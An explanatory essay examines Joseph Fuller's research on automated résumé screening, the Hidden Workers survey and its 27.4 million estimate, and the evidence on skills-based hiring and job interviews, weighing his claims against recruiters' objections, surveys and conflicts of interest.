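# Joseph Fuller on AI in recruiting and HR technology

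## Joseph Fuller's work on hiring and how hiring software sorts applicants

Joseph Fuller is a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School who studies how employers find and reject workers. His best-known argument is that companies set up the software that handles job applications with rigid requirements, which screen out people who could do the job. He also thinks that better software and better data on skills could fix much of this problem by letting employers choose people for demonstrated abilities instead of degrees, job titles or years of service, an approach supporters call skills-based hiring.

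Fuller came to the subject from consulting, as a founder and the first employee of the strategy firm Monitor Group. He ran its commercial consulting operations as chief executive until 2006, according to *Joseph B. Fuller*, his profile at Harvard's Belfer Center, and advised the firm until Deloitte bought it in 2012. At Harvard he co-leads the Managing the Future of Work project. In an interview with Devjani Roy (2022), he traced the project to surveys of the business school's alumni after the recession of 2008–09, in which respondents described the American workforce as a competitive advantage that had waned. The work reflects that origin in mostly addressing employers and appealing to their interests.

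Several of Fuller's outside posts are relevant to his work on hiring. *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, is the central study in his case against rigid screening, and it discloses that he was a paid member of Accenture's Luminary Program. Accenture, a large consultancy, also co-published the study and contributed staff time and expertise free of charge. The disclosure is five years old, and a more recent profile, Feigen Advisors' *Joseph B. Fuller*, does not mention the programme, so it is unclear whether he is still a member. The profile lists him as a senior fellow of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. Harvard Business School's *Faculty & Researchers* page lists a report on the shift to skills-based hiring that Fuller co-wrote and the institute published in 2022.

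He also chairs the board of Western Governors University. He had been a trustee since 2017 when the board elected him chair in March 2024 (Western Governors University, 2024), and the university's current list of trustees still has him in the post. The university awarded more than 290,000 degrees in the eight years before he took over and promises students skills they can use at work straight away, so it has a stake in how employers weigh degrees and skills. The Org's *Joe Fuller*, a business directory entry and a weaker source than the rest, lists him as an adviser to AdeptID, which sells software for matching people to jobs, but gives neither dates nor terms. These ties are a reason to look for confirmation of his findings from people with nothing to sell in this market, though they do not make the findings wrong.

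### From posting to interview

Employers use two kinds of program to handle job applications. An applicant tracking system (ATS) stores applications and moves them through the steps of hiring. A recruitment management system (RMS) works alongside it to advertise jobs, find candidates and score or rank them. The two overlap in practice, and Fuller and his co-authors often refer to them together as "ATS/RMS". They surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in early 2020, and 63% said their organisations used an RMS. The share was 75% in the United States.

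When a manager has a vacancy, a recruiter writes a job description or, more often, edits an old one. Someone then turns parts of that description into settings in the software: a bachelor's degree, a professional licence, a minimum number of years in a similar role. The RMS advertises the post. People fill in a form and upload a résumé, and the ATS opens a record for each of them. The software compares each record with the settings, removes those that fail a requirement, and ranks the rest, perhaps by length of experience or by how many of the advert's key words appear in the résumé. A recruiter starts reading at the top. Fuller and colleagues call an applicant a "candidate" only at this point, when the company is actively considering them. Companies typically interview four to six candidates, which is about 2% of applicants if 250 people applied.

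Hiring software filters applications and ranks them. A filter removes any application that fails its rule, whatever else the application contains, while a ranking only orders applications. For example, a filter against employment gaps of more than six months would remove a bookkeeper who spent eight months at home caring for a parent, even if she were the most experienced applicant. If the gap only counted against her in a ranking, she would drop some places but might regain them because of her experience.

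The difference between filtering and ranking shrinks when applications pile up. If a recruiter reads only the top twenty, ranking an applicant 180th has much the same effect as filtering them out. But the applicant's record is still there, and a recruiter who dislikes the first twenty can keep reading or search again. Among employers with an RMS, Fuller and colleagues found that 94% used it to "filter or rank" applicants for middle-skills jobs (those that require a credential beyond secondary school, such as an associate's degree or a professional certification, but less than a four-year degree), and 92% did so for high-skills jobs, the tier above. Because these figures combine filtering and ranking, they don't show how many employers reject people automatically.

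Filters can also be negative or affirmative. A negative filter excludes applicants for something they lack or have done, such as having no degree or a gap in employment. An affirmative filter looks for people with the skills or experience the job needs. *Hidden Workers* gives, as one example, a total of five years in technical sales and service. Many negative filters rely on a proxy, a trait that stands in for the ability an employer cares about. A degree is a proxy for diligence or writing ability, and an unbroken work history is a proxy for up-to-date skills. Proxies appeal to employers mostly because they are easy to check.

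### Three kinds of screening that go by the name of AI

Newspapers, vendors and Fuller himself tend to call all of this "AI". The term covers at least three different things, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

The simplest way hiring software sorts applicants is by a rule that the employer sets, such as rejecting everyone without a bachelor's degree. The software doesn't learn this rule from data. The same application gets the same result every time, and the employer can find out exactly why and undo the effect by changing the setting. If the rule is foolish, whoever chose it is at fault.

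Other hiring software uses models trained on past data. A developer takes records of earlier applicants or current employees, along with a measure of how things turned out, such as whether the company hired them, how long they stayed or whether they were promoted. The developer then fits a model to find which features of a person's background go with a good outcome, and the model gives each new applicant a score. Nobody has to write a rule that five years in a shop predicts success in a call centre, because the model derives that from the data, but defects in the data also affect the scores. If a "good outcome" means that the company hired the person, the scores reproduce earlier recruiters' preferences, and the data can't show how the people it never hired would have done. AdeptID sells a product of this type. Built In's *AdeptID Takes on the Labor Shortage With a $3.5M Seed* describes it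 as machine learning aimed mainly at workers without college degrees, which employers use to pick out good candidates and not to reject anyone.

A general-purpose language model, of the sort behind ChatGPT, can also read résumés. The employer gives it the job description, the résumé and an instruction in ordinary words, such as to rate the fit out of ten and give reasons. The model can recognise that someone who "ran the tills and trained new starters" has done what the advert calls retail supervision, which a key-word match would miss. But the employer has no written rule to inspect, and rewording the instruction or the résumé can change the score. One product may well combine all of these methods, using a degree rule to screen applicants first and a model to score those who pass.

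Most of Fuller's criticism is about the rules employers set for screening applicants. He told Roy that "AI-powered algorithms" inside the ATS screen out a large share of applicants, but his examples were all criteria that employers choose: an employment gap of more than six months, no college degree, a criminal conviction. *Hidden Workers* also describes the ATS as running on AI, machine learning and natural language processing, but Fuller and his co-authors asked employers which criteria they used to rank or filter people. Both the study and the interview came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

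As a remedy, Fuller and colleagues propose that employers use trained models to identify which parts of their current employees' backgrounds go with success, and then look for those things in applicants. His recent comments on language models concern who will be able to do the work, not who or what reads the résumés. In an interview with Silverthorne (2026), *Unpacking the Talent Shift That AI Could Spark*, he says generative AI could open more roles to people who are good with AI but lack credentials or experience. His evidence on screening therefore does not carry over easily to the newest tools. For example, the evidence that a six-month rule hides carers from recruiters does not show how a language model would treat the same résumés.

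### Why employers screen by machine

The usual reason given for sorting applicants with software is the volume of applications. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each of 250 applications for a single vacancy needs more than eight hours. Many employers also judge recruiters on how cheaply and quickly they fill posts. As early as 2001, human-resources managers in a survey that Fuller and colleagues cite ranked efficiency as the most important reason for bringing technology into hiring.

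The common figures don't reliably show how fast the number of applicants per job has grown. Fuller and colleagues write that the average job posting drew almost 120 applicants by the early 2010s, and that jobs posted by corporations drew an average of 250 by the end of the decade. They took the 120 from a *Forbes* article of April 2013 and the 250 from Zety, a résumé-writing site. But Sullivan (2013), in *Why You Can't Get a Job … Recruiting Explained By the Numbers*, already gave 250 as the average for a corporate opening in May 2013, one month after the *Forbes* article. The two numbers may be rival estimates for the same period, or estimates for different sorts of employer, so they are poor evidence of a doubling. ERE (2015) reported that, according to actual hiring records, customers of the recruiting-software firm Jobvite averaged 59 applications per job in 2014, fewer than either estimate.

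The recent figures are better supported. HR Dive reported an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before, based on data from 6,640 customers of the software company Employ. Greenhouse, another hiring platform, had about 254 applicants per job in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). So an average near 250 is about right now, whether or not it was in 2019.

The best series on the trend comes from Britain, where the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) has asked graduate recruiters the same question for three decades. ISE counted 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3, 86 in 2022/3, and 140 in each of the two years up to its 2025 survey, the highest on record. More than half of that increase came after 2022/3. American data also show a rise, though they count applications per hire rather than per vacancy. Recruiters now process roughly 291 applications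 per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby published by Axios (2026). The rise is partly explained by applicants' use of software that can send out applications in bulk, and employers are responding by using more software themselves.

Average application counts, however, overstate the case for sorting by machine. Metaview, which sells tools for handling crowded vacancies and so has no motive to understate the problem, found that roles opened in 2026 drew a mean of 180.6 applications but a median of only 45. The mean is higher because a minority of vacancies attract enormous numbers. Someone can read 45 applications in an hour and a half. Volume is therefore a good reason to use software to sort applicants for a popular opening at a famous employer, but a much weaker one for the typical job.

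### Degree requirements and the start of the argument

Fuller's argument began with one criterion employers use to sort applicants, the four-year degree, and drew more on the text of job advertisements than on software. He and Manjari Raman wrote *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017) with colleagues, and Accenture, the non-profit Grads of Life and Harvard Business School published it together. The report describes "degree inflation", in which employers asked for a degree in jobs that people without one were already doing. In its most striking example, 67% of American postings for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a college degree, while 16% of the people employed in that job had one.

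Job postings show how much education employers ask for, and the education of people already in the job is a rough guide to what the work requires. Where the two differ by 51 percentage points, many employers are asking for more education than the work has needed. In 2021, Fuller and colleagues wrote that such employers were "inflicting a skills shortage on themselves".

A job posting describes the next hire, whose work may differ from that of people already in the job. Supervisors who started in 1995 learned their trade on different machines, and their successors may need more schooling. Fuller and his co-authors accept much of this, describing sales jobs that now require the use of customer databases and graphic-design jobs that now require programming. But they dispute that a degree is the right test for the new skills, and they cite a survey in which 38% of graduates said they rarely or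 only occasionally used at work what they had learned at university. The gap for production supervisors cannot settle that dispute alone, since it shows that people without degrees hold the job, not how well they would do it after it changes.

A written degree requirement is partly a preference, and a manager who likes an applicant can waive it. When an ATS filters on the requirement, there are no exceptions, because the manager never learns that the applicant exists. Such a filter for production supervisors would reject 84% of the people then doing the job if they applied for it. *Hidden Workers* extended the argument to employment gaps, convictions and the other criteria that employers build into their systems.

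## The case that rigid filters reject qualified people, and the recruiters' reply

The problem Fuller describes starts with the job description, before any software is involved. For a new middle-skills posting, 72% of the employers in the *Hidden Workers* survey reused the old description or changed it only slightly, and 8% wrote a new one. For high-skills jobs, the shares were 38% and 25%. Edits tend to add requirements, such as a certificate or a software package, and nobody has much reason to remove any. Fuller and colleagues compare the accumulated requirements to the rings of a tree. Only about a third of employers asked hiring managers or people already in the job to help with the description, so whoever edits it may not know which requirements still matter. In *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* (Communications of the ACM), Fuller calls job descriptions "elephantine", citing adverts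 for retail clerks that ask for an average of 30 skills when four or five attributes are associated with success.

Once someone enters these items as filters, the software enforces the desirable ones as strictly as the essential ones. Fuller told the magazine that employers had screened out nurses for lacking experience or degrees in computer programming, when the job only required them to use a computer. Retail workers trained in inventory management had been rejected because they had no experience cleaning shop floors. He also cites graphic designers, but that example is weaker, since *Hidden Workers* itself lists programming among the skills that design jobs now require. He gives no figure for how often this happens.

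Applicants can also be rejected for describing the right skill in the wrong words, and Fuller advises them to copy the advert's language exactly. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) simulates this problem by comparing exact word-matching with software that compares meanings. Differences in wording alone are enough to cause false rejections under exact matching. The simulated data include these differences by design, so the result shows how the error arises but not how common it is. *The Technological Rejection* (Islam, 2026) discusses a reported case in which a keyword filter rejected a hiring manager for an opening on his own team.

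The filters also compound. In an invented example, an employer sets four filters, 70% of applicants pass each one, and passing one has no bearing on passing the others. Only 24% of applicants pass all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which leaves 60 out of 250, although no single filter looked severe. If 50 of the 250 could do the job, and the filters had nothing to do with ability, 38 of those 50 would be rejected.

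In practice, the same people often fail several filters, so more than 24% get through, and some filters, such as one for a nursing licence, remove people who cannot do the job. Even so, filters "aggregate", as Fuller puts it in WorkingNation's *AI-powered hiring systems screen out qualified talent*, so people who are 80% or 90% of the way to being qualified drop out before a person has assessed them.

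Some of the people Fuller means by that phrase would need training before they could do the job, and an employer that turns them down may have judged their ability correctly and decided not to pay for the training. Losing good applicants also doesn't always hurt the employer. In the invented example, 12 capable people remain, which is plenty for a company that interviews four to six. The loss matters to the company when capable applicants are scarce, and the survey evidence on scarcity is mixed. Across the three countries, 69% of executives said they had fewer candidates than they needed, yet 66% of American executives said it was easy to find the right talent.

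The employment-gap filter is the clearest example of a rule that discards information. Employers use it as a proxy for up-to-date skills, but the software only measures the time between two dates on a résumé. It treats a difficult pregnancy, a spouse's military posting and a year of fruitless searching alike, and it removes people whose skills are still good along with those whose skills are out of date. The filter can also keep people out of work. Someone five months out of work who loses out to a stronger applicant may be past the limit by the next application, and every employer that uses the filter will then reject them, however well they otherwise match the job.

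The study's best evidence that employers ask for more than they need comes from the people they hired. Of the executives, 47% said that half or fewer of their middle-skills hires over the previous three years had met every requirement in the posting. Only 21% said that all their high-skills hires had. These employers can't have thought every requirement essential. But many listed requirements evidently never become filters, which counts against the strongest version of Fuller's argument. If the software removed everyone who missed any requirement, most of the hires who fell short could not have got the job unless they were referred or otherwise bypassed the system.

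### What the surveys measured

*Hidden Workers* draws on two online surveys run by an outside firm. The first, in January and February 2020, covered 2,275 executives, about 760 each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. They were chief executives, heads of human resources and other senior people at companies with at least 50 employees. The second, in May and June 2020, covered 8,720 workers in the same countries. Of these, 4,250 were hidden workers at the time, and 4,470 had been hidden workers but had since found work. Lockdowns had begun before the second survey, so its questionnaire included a reminder to answer about working life before the pandemic.

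Several of the best-known results come from only some of the executives. The table converts them into shares of everyone surveyed.

| Result | Share reported | Who answered | Share of all employers surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an RMS | 63% | All employers | 63% |
| Filters or ranks middle-skills applicants with it | 94% | RMS users | 59% |
| Filters out middle-skills applicants with a gap of over six months | 48% | RMS users that filter or rank with it | 28% |
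| Believes its hiring system screens out qualified middle-skills applicants | 94% | RMS users | 59% |
| Believes the same of high-skills applicants | 88% | RMS users | 55% |

Fuller told WorkingNation that almost 50% of American employers use the gap filter, and Communications of the ACM quotes him as saying half. The survey results imply about 28% across the three countries (63% × 94% × 48%). Using the American rate of RMS use, 75%, gives about 34%, if the other two percentages are the same there. The true share could be higher, because employers without an RMS can apply a gap rule in their ATS or by hand, and the survey did not measure how many do.

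There are also reasons to doubt the 48%. The survey question listed twelve criteria, including "employment gaps in resume" with a seven-month period as the example, and executives said whether their company's RMS used each one to rank or filter people. For every criterion, the share choosing ranking and the share choosing filtering were both between 32% and 51%. If executives were reporting the actual settings of their software, the shares would probably differ more between criteria as unlike as a criminal record, a work permit and a preference for working alone. Some executives, especially chief executives, may not have known the settings.

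The 94% and 88% combine three different answers. When asked whether their hiring system filtered out people who could do a middle-skills job but didn't fit the exact criteria, 27% of executives answered "always", 36% "often" and 32% "sometimes" (the parts exceed 94% because of rounding). For high-skills jobs the split was 28%, 34% and 26%. So a little over 60% of RMS users thought it happened often or always, which is still a striking admission. "Sometimes" is a much weaker one. An executive could truthfully give that answer if the company lost one good applicant a year, or even if a person read every application, since no selection method is free of mistakes.

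Fuller and colleagues write that managers would never accept "an equivalent error rate" in their supply chains, but their survey doesn't contain an error rate. It shows how many employers believe they reject qualified applicants, not how many qualified applicants they reject. Nobody checked the executives' opinions against rejected applications, which would be difficult because employers never find out how the people they rejected would have performed. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much screening software prolongs job searches.

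The study offers some evidence that hidden workers perform well once hired. At companies that had hired more than 40 of them in the past year, around 60% of executives rated hidden workers' productivity, attendance and quality of work as better than those of other recruits. But 30% to 35% of executives at companies that had hired none that year gave the same rating, so the ratings seem to reflect general opinions of hidden workers as well as experience with them. Companies that hire many hidden workers may also choose them carefully or train them well.

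The workers' answers can't settle the matter either, because someone who applies and hears nothing can't tell whether a filter, a recruiter or a better applicant was the reason. Those who had applied for jobs reported an average of 25 applications over five years, which led to about five invitations to a further round and 1.7 full-time offers. The country averages are higher, at 32 applications in Germany, 117 in the United States and 173 in the United Kingdom. An overall average can't be lower than the average in every country, so the two sets of figures must treat the data differently. Both sets show that these people struggled to find work.

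### How the 27.4 million estimate was made

The study's most quoted number is its estimate of 27.4 million hidden workers in the United States. Fuller and his co-authors built this estimate in three stages from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

| Stage | Working part-time | Long-term unemployed | Not looking for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 million | 1.2 million | 5.2 million | 12.3 million |
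| Plus likely movers into full-time work | 12.6 million | 1.2 million | 7.8 million | 21.6 million |
| What-if scenario | 17.2 million | 1.2 million | 9.0 million | 27.4 million |

The base is people whose answers to the government survey suggest they want more work. It includes part-timers who cannot get full-time hours for economic reasons, people who have been looking for a job for 27 weeks or longer, and people who have stopped looking but would like a job.

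The second stage adds people who had not said they wanted a full-time job but seemed likely to take one. Each year some people who work part-time by choice, or who say they don't want a job, move into full-time work. The model projects how many will do so from the actual rates for different groups, and counts them as hidden too.

The last stage is hypothetical. The model estimates how many more people would move into full-time work if being a woman, having a disability, caring for relatives or living on a low family income could not reduce their chance of doing so. This adds 5.8 million people, and the two modelled stages together account for 15.1 million of the 27.4 million, or 55%.

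None of the three stages uses data about job applications or hiring software. Of the final total of 27.4 million people, 17.2 million already work part-time, 11.3 million of them for reasons such as family duties, health or partial retirement. Another 9 million are not looking for a job, so employers' software has had little recent chance to reject them. Some may have given up after many rejections, as Fuller and his colleagues argue, but the model cannot separate them from people who stopped for other reasons. The total is an estimate of how many Americans might work more if circumstances were different. The model covers only the United States, and no equivalent calculation supports the claim of similar proportions in Britain and Germany.

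Press reports presented the estimate as a count of rejected applicants. According to the World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are 'hiding' candidates from recruiters*, such systems "are stopping an estimated 27 million people from finding full-time work". The article also swaps the figures for two of the categories, so that the long-term unemployed make up 33% of hidden workers instead of 4%. Fuller himself encouraged the first mistake in his January 2022 interview with Roy, when he said of screening by ATS that "over 25 million Americans are affected by this phenomenon", a claim his study does not support.

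### Whether the software or the employer rejects people

Recruiters objected to the idea that software rejects people by itself. A commentary on the trade site ERE dismissed the headlines as clickbait and pointed out that, according to the study itself, employers enter the requirements. "Some employers are choosing to use the software this way," its author wrote. The author agreed that hiring needed an overhaul, and asked why employers keep settings that they admit make them miss good people.

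How often systems reject people automatically depends on what counts as a rejection. Enhancv interviewed 25 American recruiters in September and October 2025 for *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume*, and 23 said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for content or formatting. The other two had switched on rules that did. But 84% relied on knockout questions, yes-or-no questions on the application form that can trigger a rejection. One recruiter's system removed applicants who answered that they did not have a bachelor's degree. Another recruiter estimated that a question about residence and visa sponsorship removed about 30% of applicants for technical jobs.

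The degree question is the kind of negative filter that Fuller criticises. Enhancv can call automatic rejections "extremely rare" because it doesn't count those made by knockout questions. Its interviews show how recruiters describe their own practice, but 25 people are too few to estimate a national rate. Enhancv also sells résumé-building software to job seekers.

A larger survey found more automatic rejection. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026) covered 1,000 American hiring managers, 71% of whom said their companies used an ATS. It found that 37% let the ATS screen out applications on criteria they had set, while 49% reviewed résumés personally and used the software to flag, rank or organise them. These shares total more than 71%, so they probably describe ATS users only, which would mean that about 26% of all the managers let the software reject people. Asked separately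 about AI, 19% said it screened out some candidates under rules that people had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Resume Genius also sells résumé software. Its figures fit both the recruiters' claim that AI seldom decides alone and Fuller's claim that rules remove many people before anyone reads their applications.

Managers' accounts may understate the role of software, because people don't always recognise an automated decision as one. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The regulator found that employers were in practice making decisions without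 meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on voluntary discussions, not an audit, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it is a reason to be cautious about any survey in which employers report that a person always decides, including the ones the recruiters rely on.

For its *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), Resume Genius asked 1,500 American hiring managers in June 2026 about unexplained employment gaps. Only 12% saw a gap as a significant negative, and 63% said it raised questions but deserved an explanation. This seems to contradict the claim that employers reject people for a gap alone, but the survey asked about managers' attitudes, not their companies' filter settings. A manager may be willing to hear an explanation from an applicant whom a recruiter's filter has already removed. In the same survey, 58% said their companies used AI to screen applications,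 up from 35% in 2025, so the share of employers that reject automatically may be changing quickly.

Fuller and the recruiters mostly agree on who is to blame. He told Communications of the ACM that the fault lies with the specification, because "code just does what it's asked to". He thinks software companies are carrying out their customers' flawed idea, but that they should warn customers that narrow criteria will exclude strong candidates. His references elsewhere to "AI-powered algorithms" that screen people out have obscured this agreement.

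The remark about code holds for a degree rule but less well for models that learn from data. The magazine recounts that in 2018 a company vetting a résumé-screening tool discovered that it treated being named Jared and playing lacrosse as the marks of an ideal candidate, though no one had specified either. Even where people set the criteria, they may not know how the software applies them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes analysts who choose the search criteria and review the results themselves, but the supplier did not tell the agency or the auditors how the software matches and ranks people. An employer in that position is responsible for the criteria but cannot fully explain why a particular person is missing from the results.

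The main remaining disagreement is whether the rules are reasonable. Recruiters describe a question about degrees as a check on minimum qualifications, while Fuller calls it a proxy that removes capable people. Which view is right depends on the job, and neither the surveys nor the interviews tested whether the applicants who were screened out could have done the work.

The two sides also differ over what would happen if employers removed the filters. The recruiters who spoke to Enhancv blamed the number of applications, and several said they stop reading once they have enough strong candidates. One called the process "first-come, first-served". If they are right, recruiters still wouldn't read many of the applications that filters now reject. Fuller would go further than removing the filters by having employers search for people with the skills a job needs. This would help these applicants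 only if the search moved them high enough up the list for a recruiter to reach them.

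## The case that AI and skills data can make skills-based hiring practical, and the doubts

In 2021, Fuller and colleagues proposed that employers rewrite job descriptions around the few skills that are associated with good performance, replace negative filters with affirmative ones, and judge recruiters by how their hires turn out. In one of their examples, an employer replaces the filter "college graduate" with "cumulative five years of technical sales and service experience in B2B devices", meaning equipment that one business sells to another. Suppose a maker of hospital scanners needs a sales representative, and these four people apply.

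| Applicant | "College graduate" | Five years in technical sales and service |
|---|---|---|
| History degree, one year selling software | Passes | Fails |
| No degree, three years repairing hospital scanners, two years caring for a parent, two and a half years selling laboratory equipment | Fails | Passes |
| No degree, four years as a rival's top scanner seller | Fails | Fails |
| Engineering degree, six years selling scanners | Passes | Passes |

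The new filter accepts the scanner repairer, whom the old one would have rejected. Because the criterion includes the word "cumulative", the software adds up her two periods in the trade and ignores the break between them. The filter also removes the history graduate, so the recruiter has no more applications to read than before. But it rejects the rival's top seller for being a year short. The employer could avoid that by using the criterion to rank applicants instead of filtering them.

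The example also asks for five years in a relevant trade, although supporters of skills-based hiring want employers to stop choosing people by years of service. Time in a relevant trade is probably a better proxy for skill than a degree, but it doesn't measure skill directly.

Recruiters have little reason to look for the scanner repairer while employers judge them on cost and speed. Fuller and colleagues would judge recruiters on how long new hires take to become fully productive, how many leave, how long they stay and how often they are promoted. These results take months or years to appear, and they don't depend only on the recruiter. Fuller said in a June 2025 Advertising Week interview, *Bridging the Workforce Divide with Harvard’s Joseph Fuller*, that companies which track such things regularly find that about 20% of the supervisors of entry-level workers account for about 80% of the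 high flyers. If so, a recruiter's score would depend heavily on which supervisors the new hires worked for.

### The missing data on skills

An employer also has to know which skills to look for. Fuller described to Advertising Week how AI might work this out from current employees, using marketing analysts as an example. The software would search the company's personnel files for its highest-rated analysts and those who rose quickly, excluding anyone who left within months. It would also look up how rivals' analysts describe themselves on LinkedIn, read trade magazines and current job adverts, and list what the successful people have in common. Fuller expected such tools soon and named two companies that had begun to build them, AdeptID and BrightHire. A business directory lists him as an adviser to AdeptID.

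Few companies have employed enough marketing analysts for this to work with their own files alone. If software checks 100 background traits that have nothing to do with success, about five will pass the usual statistical test by chance, and with only 30 analysts a real pattern is hard to tell from those five. The files also cover only people the company chose to hire, which creates other risks. Pooling data from many employers would help with the small numbers, but only if they describe work in the same terms.

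Employers mostly don't use the same terms for jobs and skills. One company's field engineer is another's service technician, and "project management" can mean running the construction of a hospital or updating a spreadsheet. A skills taxonomy, a shared list of skills with definitions, would let software match people to jobs across companies. Fuller and colleagues criticised employers for declining to help develop or adopt industry-wide lists, calling that refusal a false economy. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute and a frequent co-author of Fuller's, makes a similar point in HCAMag's *Credential fluency emerges as key hiring edge in skills-first era*: "The biggest barrier today isn't talent. It's translation."

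Certificates don't solve the problem, because there are too many of them. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.1 million distinct credentials in the United States by 2024. Any list of skills also goes out of date. In 2021 Fuller and colleagues cited a World Economic Forum suggestion that 40% of skills across industries were unstable or changing. They warned that hiring systems built on long lists of current skills tend to favour people who already hold the same job elsewhere. An affirmative filter for the latest software would have the same effect.

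Fuller expects AI to supply the missing data. Around the start of 2024, he told Paul Fain's newsletter The Job, in *How Workers Rise*, that he expected little progress for workers without degrees over the next couple of years, but serious progress on skills-based hiring within five to ten, because AI would create data on the skills that go with each job. Employers could then stop relying on degrees, grade averages, current pay and speed of promotion. This is plausible because a language model can read millions of adverts and work histories and recognise when two differently worded entries describe the same task, so no committee has to list each job's skills by hand.

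The five-to-ten-year window runs from about 2029 to 2034, so it is too early to judge the forecast. But the forecast covers only part of the problem, because an employer that knows a job requires fault diagnosis still has to find out which applicants can do it. Fuller and colleagues conceded in 2021 that social skills, which they expected to matter more as machines took over routine work, are hard to assess by using algorithms to analyze applications and interviews. Fuller's marketing-analyst example also relies on a proxy he had hoped to eliminate, since the software would identify the best analysts by how quickly they were promoted.

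Fuller said on a podcast released in June 2025 that skills-based organisations were "still more an aspiration than a reality", a remark Schelstraete (2025) published that October in *Learn fast or fall behind*. The podcast's host, TechWolf, sells skills data to large employers, so it benefits when they believe they lack it. TechWolf's summary of the episode, *Why Skills-Based HR Is Still Stuck* (2025), also advises employers to redesign their hiring and promotion processes rather than add skills to the old ones, which they can't do with better data alone.

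### How far hiring has changed

Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) provide the best measure of the early effort in *Skills-Based Hiring*. They used job postings to follow about 770,000 roles at large American employers, where a role means one occupation at one employer. Between 2014 and 2023, employers dropped a degree requirement from about 27,000 of them. For 11,332 of these roles, they could use a database of 65 million career histories to see who was hired before and after the change, and they compared the results with similar roles at similar firms. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

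They then extended this to the whole country. About 3.6% of roles had dropped the requirement, and 3.6% × 3.5% × 77 million hires a year gives about 97,000 extra hires of people without degrees. They described this as fewer than one hire in 700, though it is closer to one in 800. The calculation assumes that the rest of the economy behaves like large employers. It also doesn't measure the full extent of skills-based hiring, because it leaves out people hired for their skills into jobs that never required a degree.

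Firms varied widely around the average. The researchers found a lasting rise, averaging 18%, in hires without degrees at 37% of firms. Another 45% changed their adverts but not their hiring, and the remaining 18% made early gains and then lost them.

Fuller misdescribed the main result when he told Advertising Week that only about 3.5% of the jobs opened up by removing a degree requirement had gone to people without degrees. The share of hires without degrees actually rose by 3.5 percentage points, and it was already more than 40% while the adverts still asked for a degree. So employers can't have been strictly enforcing the written requirement in many of these roles, and removing it had less to change. Sigelman and colleagues also found that the firms that changed in name only had started with a somewhat higher share of hires without degrees. They suggest that those firms may already have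 hired many of the strong candidates.

Fuller puts more weight on the hiring manager's fears. He described to Advertising Week a manager who interviews five people, one without a degree. The manager, the manager's boss and everyone who has held the job are graduates. If a graduate fails, nobody blames the manager for the choice, but if the person without a degree fails, the boss will ask why the manager took the risk. New measures for recruiters wouldn't change this, because the manager makes the final choice.

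Evidence from 2026 shows the same gap between policy and hiring. In a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey, 70% of employers said they used skills-based hiring, up from 65% a year earlier, according to Interview Query's *NACE Says Communication Skills Still Beat AI Skills in Interviews*. A Lumina Foundation-Gallup survey of 2,000 American employers asked more specifically about degree requirements. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* reports that 23% had removed them from some roles in the past three years and another 20% were doing so.

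Rao and her co-authors studied hiring itself at more than 1,000 large American employers. Where companies removed degree requirements, the share of hires holding a non-degree credential, such as a cloud-computing certificate, was only 2 percentage points higher. This measures something different from the 3.5 points, because it counts graduates who have a certificate and leaves out skilled workers who don't. But the publishers, OneTen and the Burning Glass Institute, both promote hiring without degrees, so they had no reason to understate the effect. Rao and her co-authors blame practical obstacles, including hiring managers' lack of tools for assessing skills objectively.

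Most employers also still prefer candidates with a degree, and nearly half expect AI to make degrees more important over the next five years, according to Marken and Malek Ash (2026), in *Employers' Confidence in Higher Education Undaunted by AI*, a Gallup report from October. Fuller predicts the opposite, and although these employers may be wrong, his forecast depends on their decisions.

### What interviewers ask about

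Employers still have to interview the people that the software finds. In *Job Interviews Aren't Evaluating the Right Skills*, Fuller, Sesser and Leeds (2025) compared the skills in job descriptions with those that interviewers asked about, using 23,000 interview transcripts from 44 companies. Interviewers often returned to the same skills instead of covering the rest, and fewer than 3% of interviews included questions about AI. The version in the March–April 2026 issue of *Harvard Business Review*, *Job Interviews Aren't Focusing on AI Skills. They Should*, adds that interviewers assessed technical skills and experience less rigorously than soft skills.

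Keeling's *93% of candidates aren’t asked about 2025’s top skill* gives further figures from the research on behalf of TestGorilla, which sells skills tests. First interviews touched on 80% of the skills in the job description, but 93% of candidates had faced no question about AI even after three interviews. This is consistent with the figure of 2.5% of interviews including such a question, since at that rate about 7% of people would be asked one over three interviews.

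Two of the three authors work for BrightHire, which sells software for recording and analysing interviews and so has a stake in the result. Ben Sesser is its co-founder and chief executive, and William Leeds is its head of data science. BrightHire's *Inside our HBR Research* presents the study as an analysis by BrightHire and *Harvard Business Review*. It doesn't identify the source of the interviews, but they probably came from BrightHire's customers. The authors recommend structured interview guides, training for interviewers and audits of interviews against job descriptions. The audits would be much easier with a recording tool. Fuller had praised BrightHire to Advertising Week two months before the article appeared.

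The counts have limits, though these don't make them wrong. A transcript doesn't show what happened outside the interview, such as a coding test, or why the manager chose as they did. The 3% is a share of all interviews, including any for jobs where AI hardly matters. But companies that record their interviews probably take more care over them than most, so interviews elsewhere may be worse.

If the findings hold generally, they weaken the case for fixing the software first. Suppose the scanner maker's new filter gets the repairer an interview because of her technical experience. Three interviewers all ask how she handles difficult customers, and none asks how she would trace a fault. The manager then has no evidence about the skill that got her the interview, but can see that the other finalist has an engineering degree.

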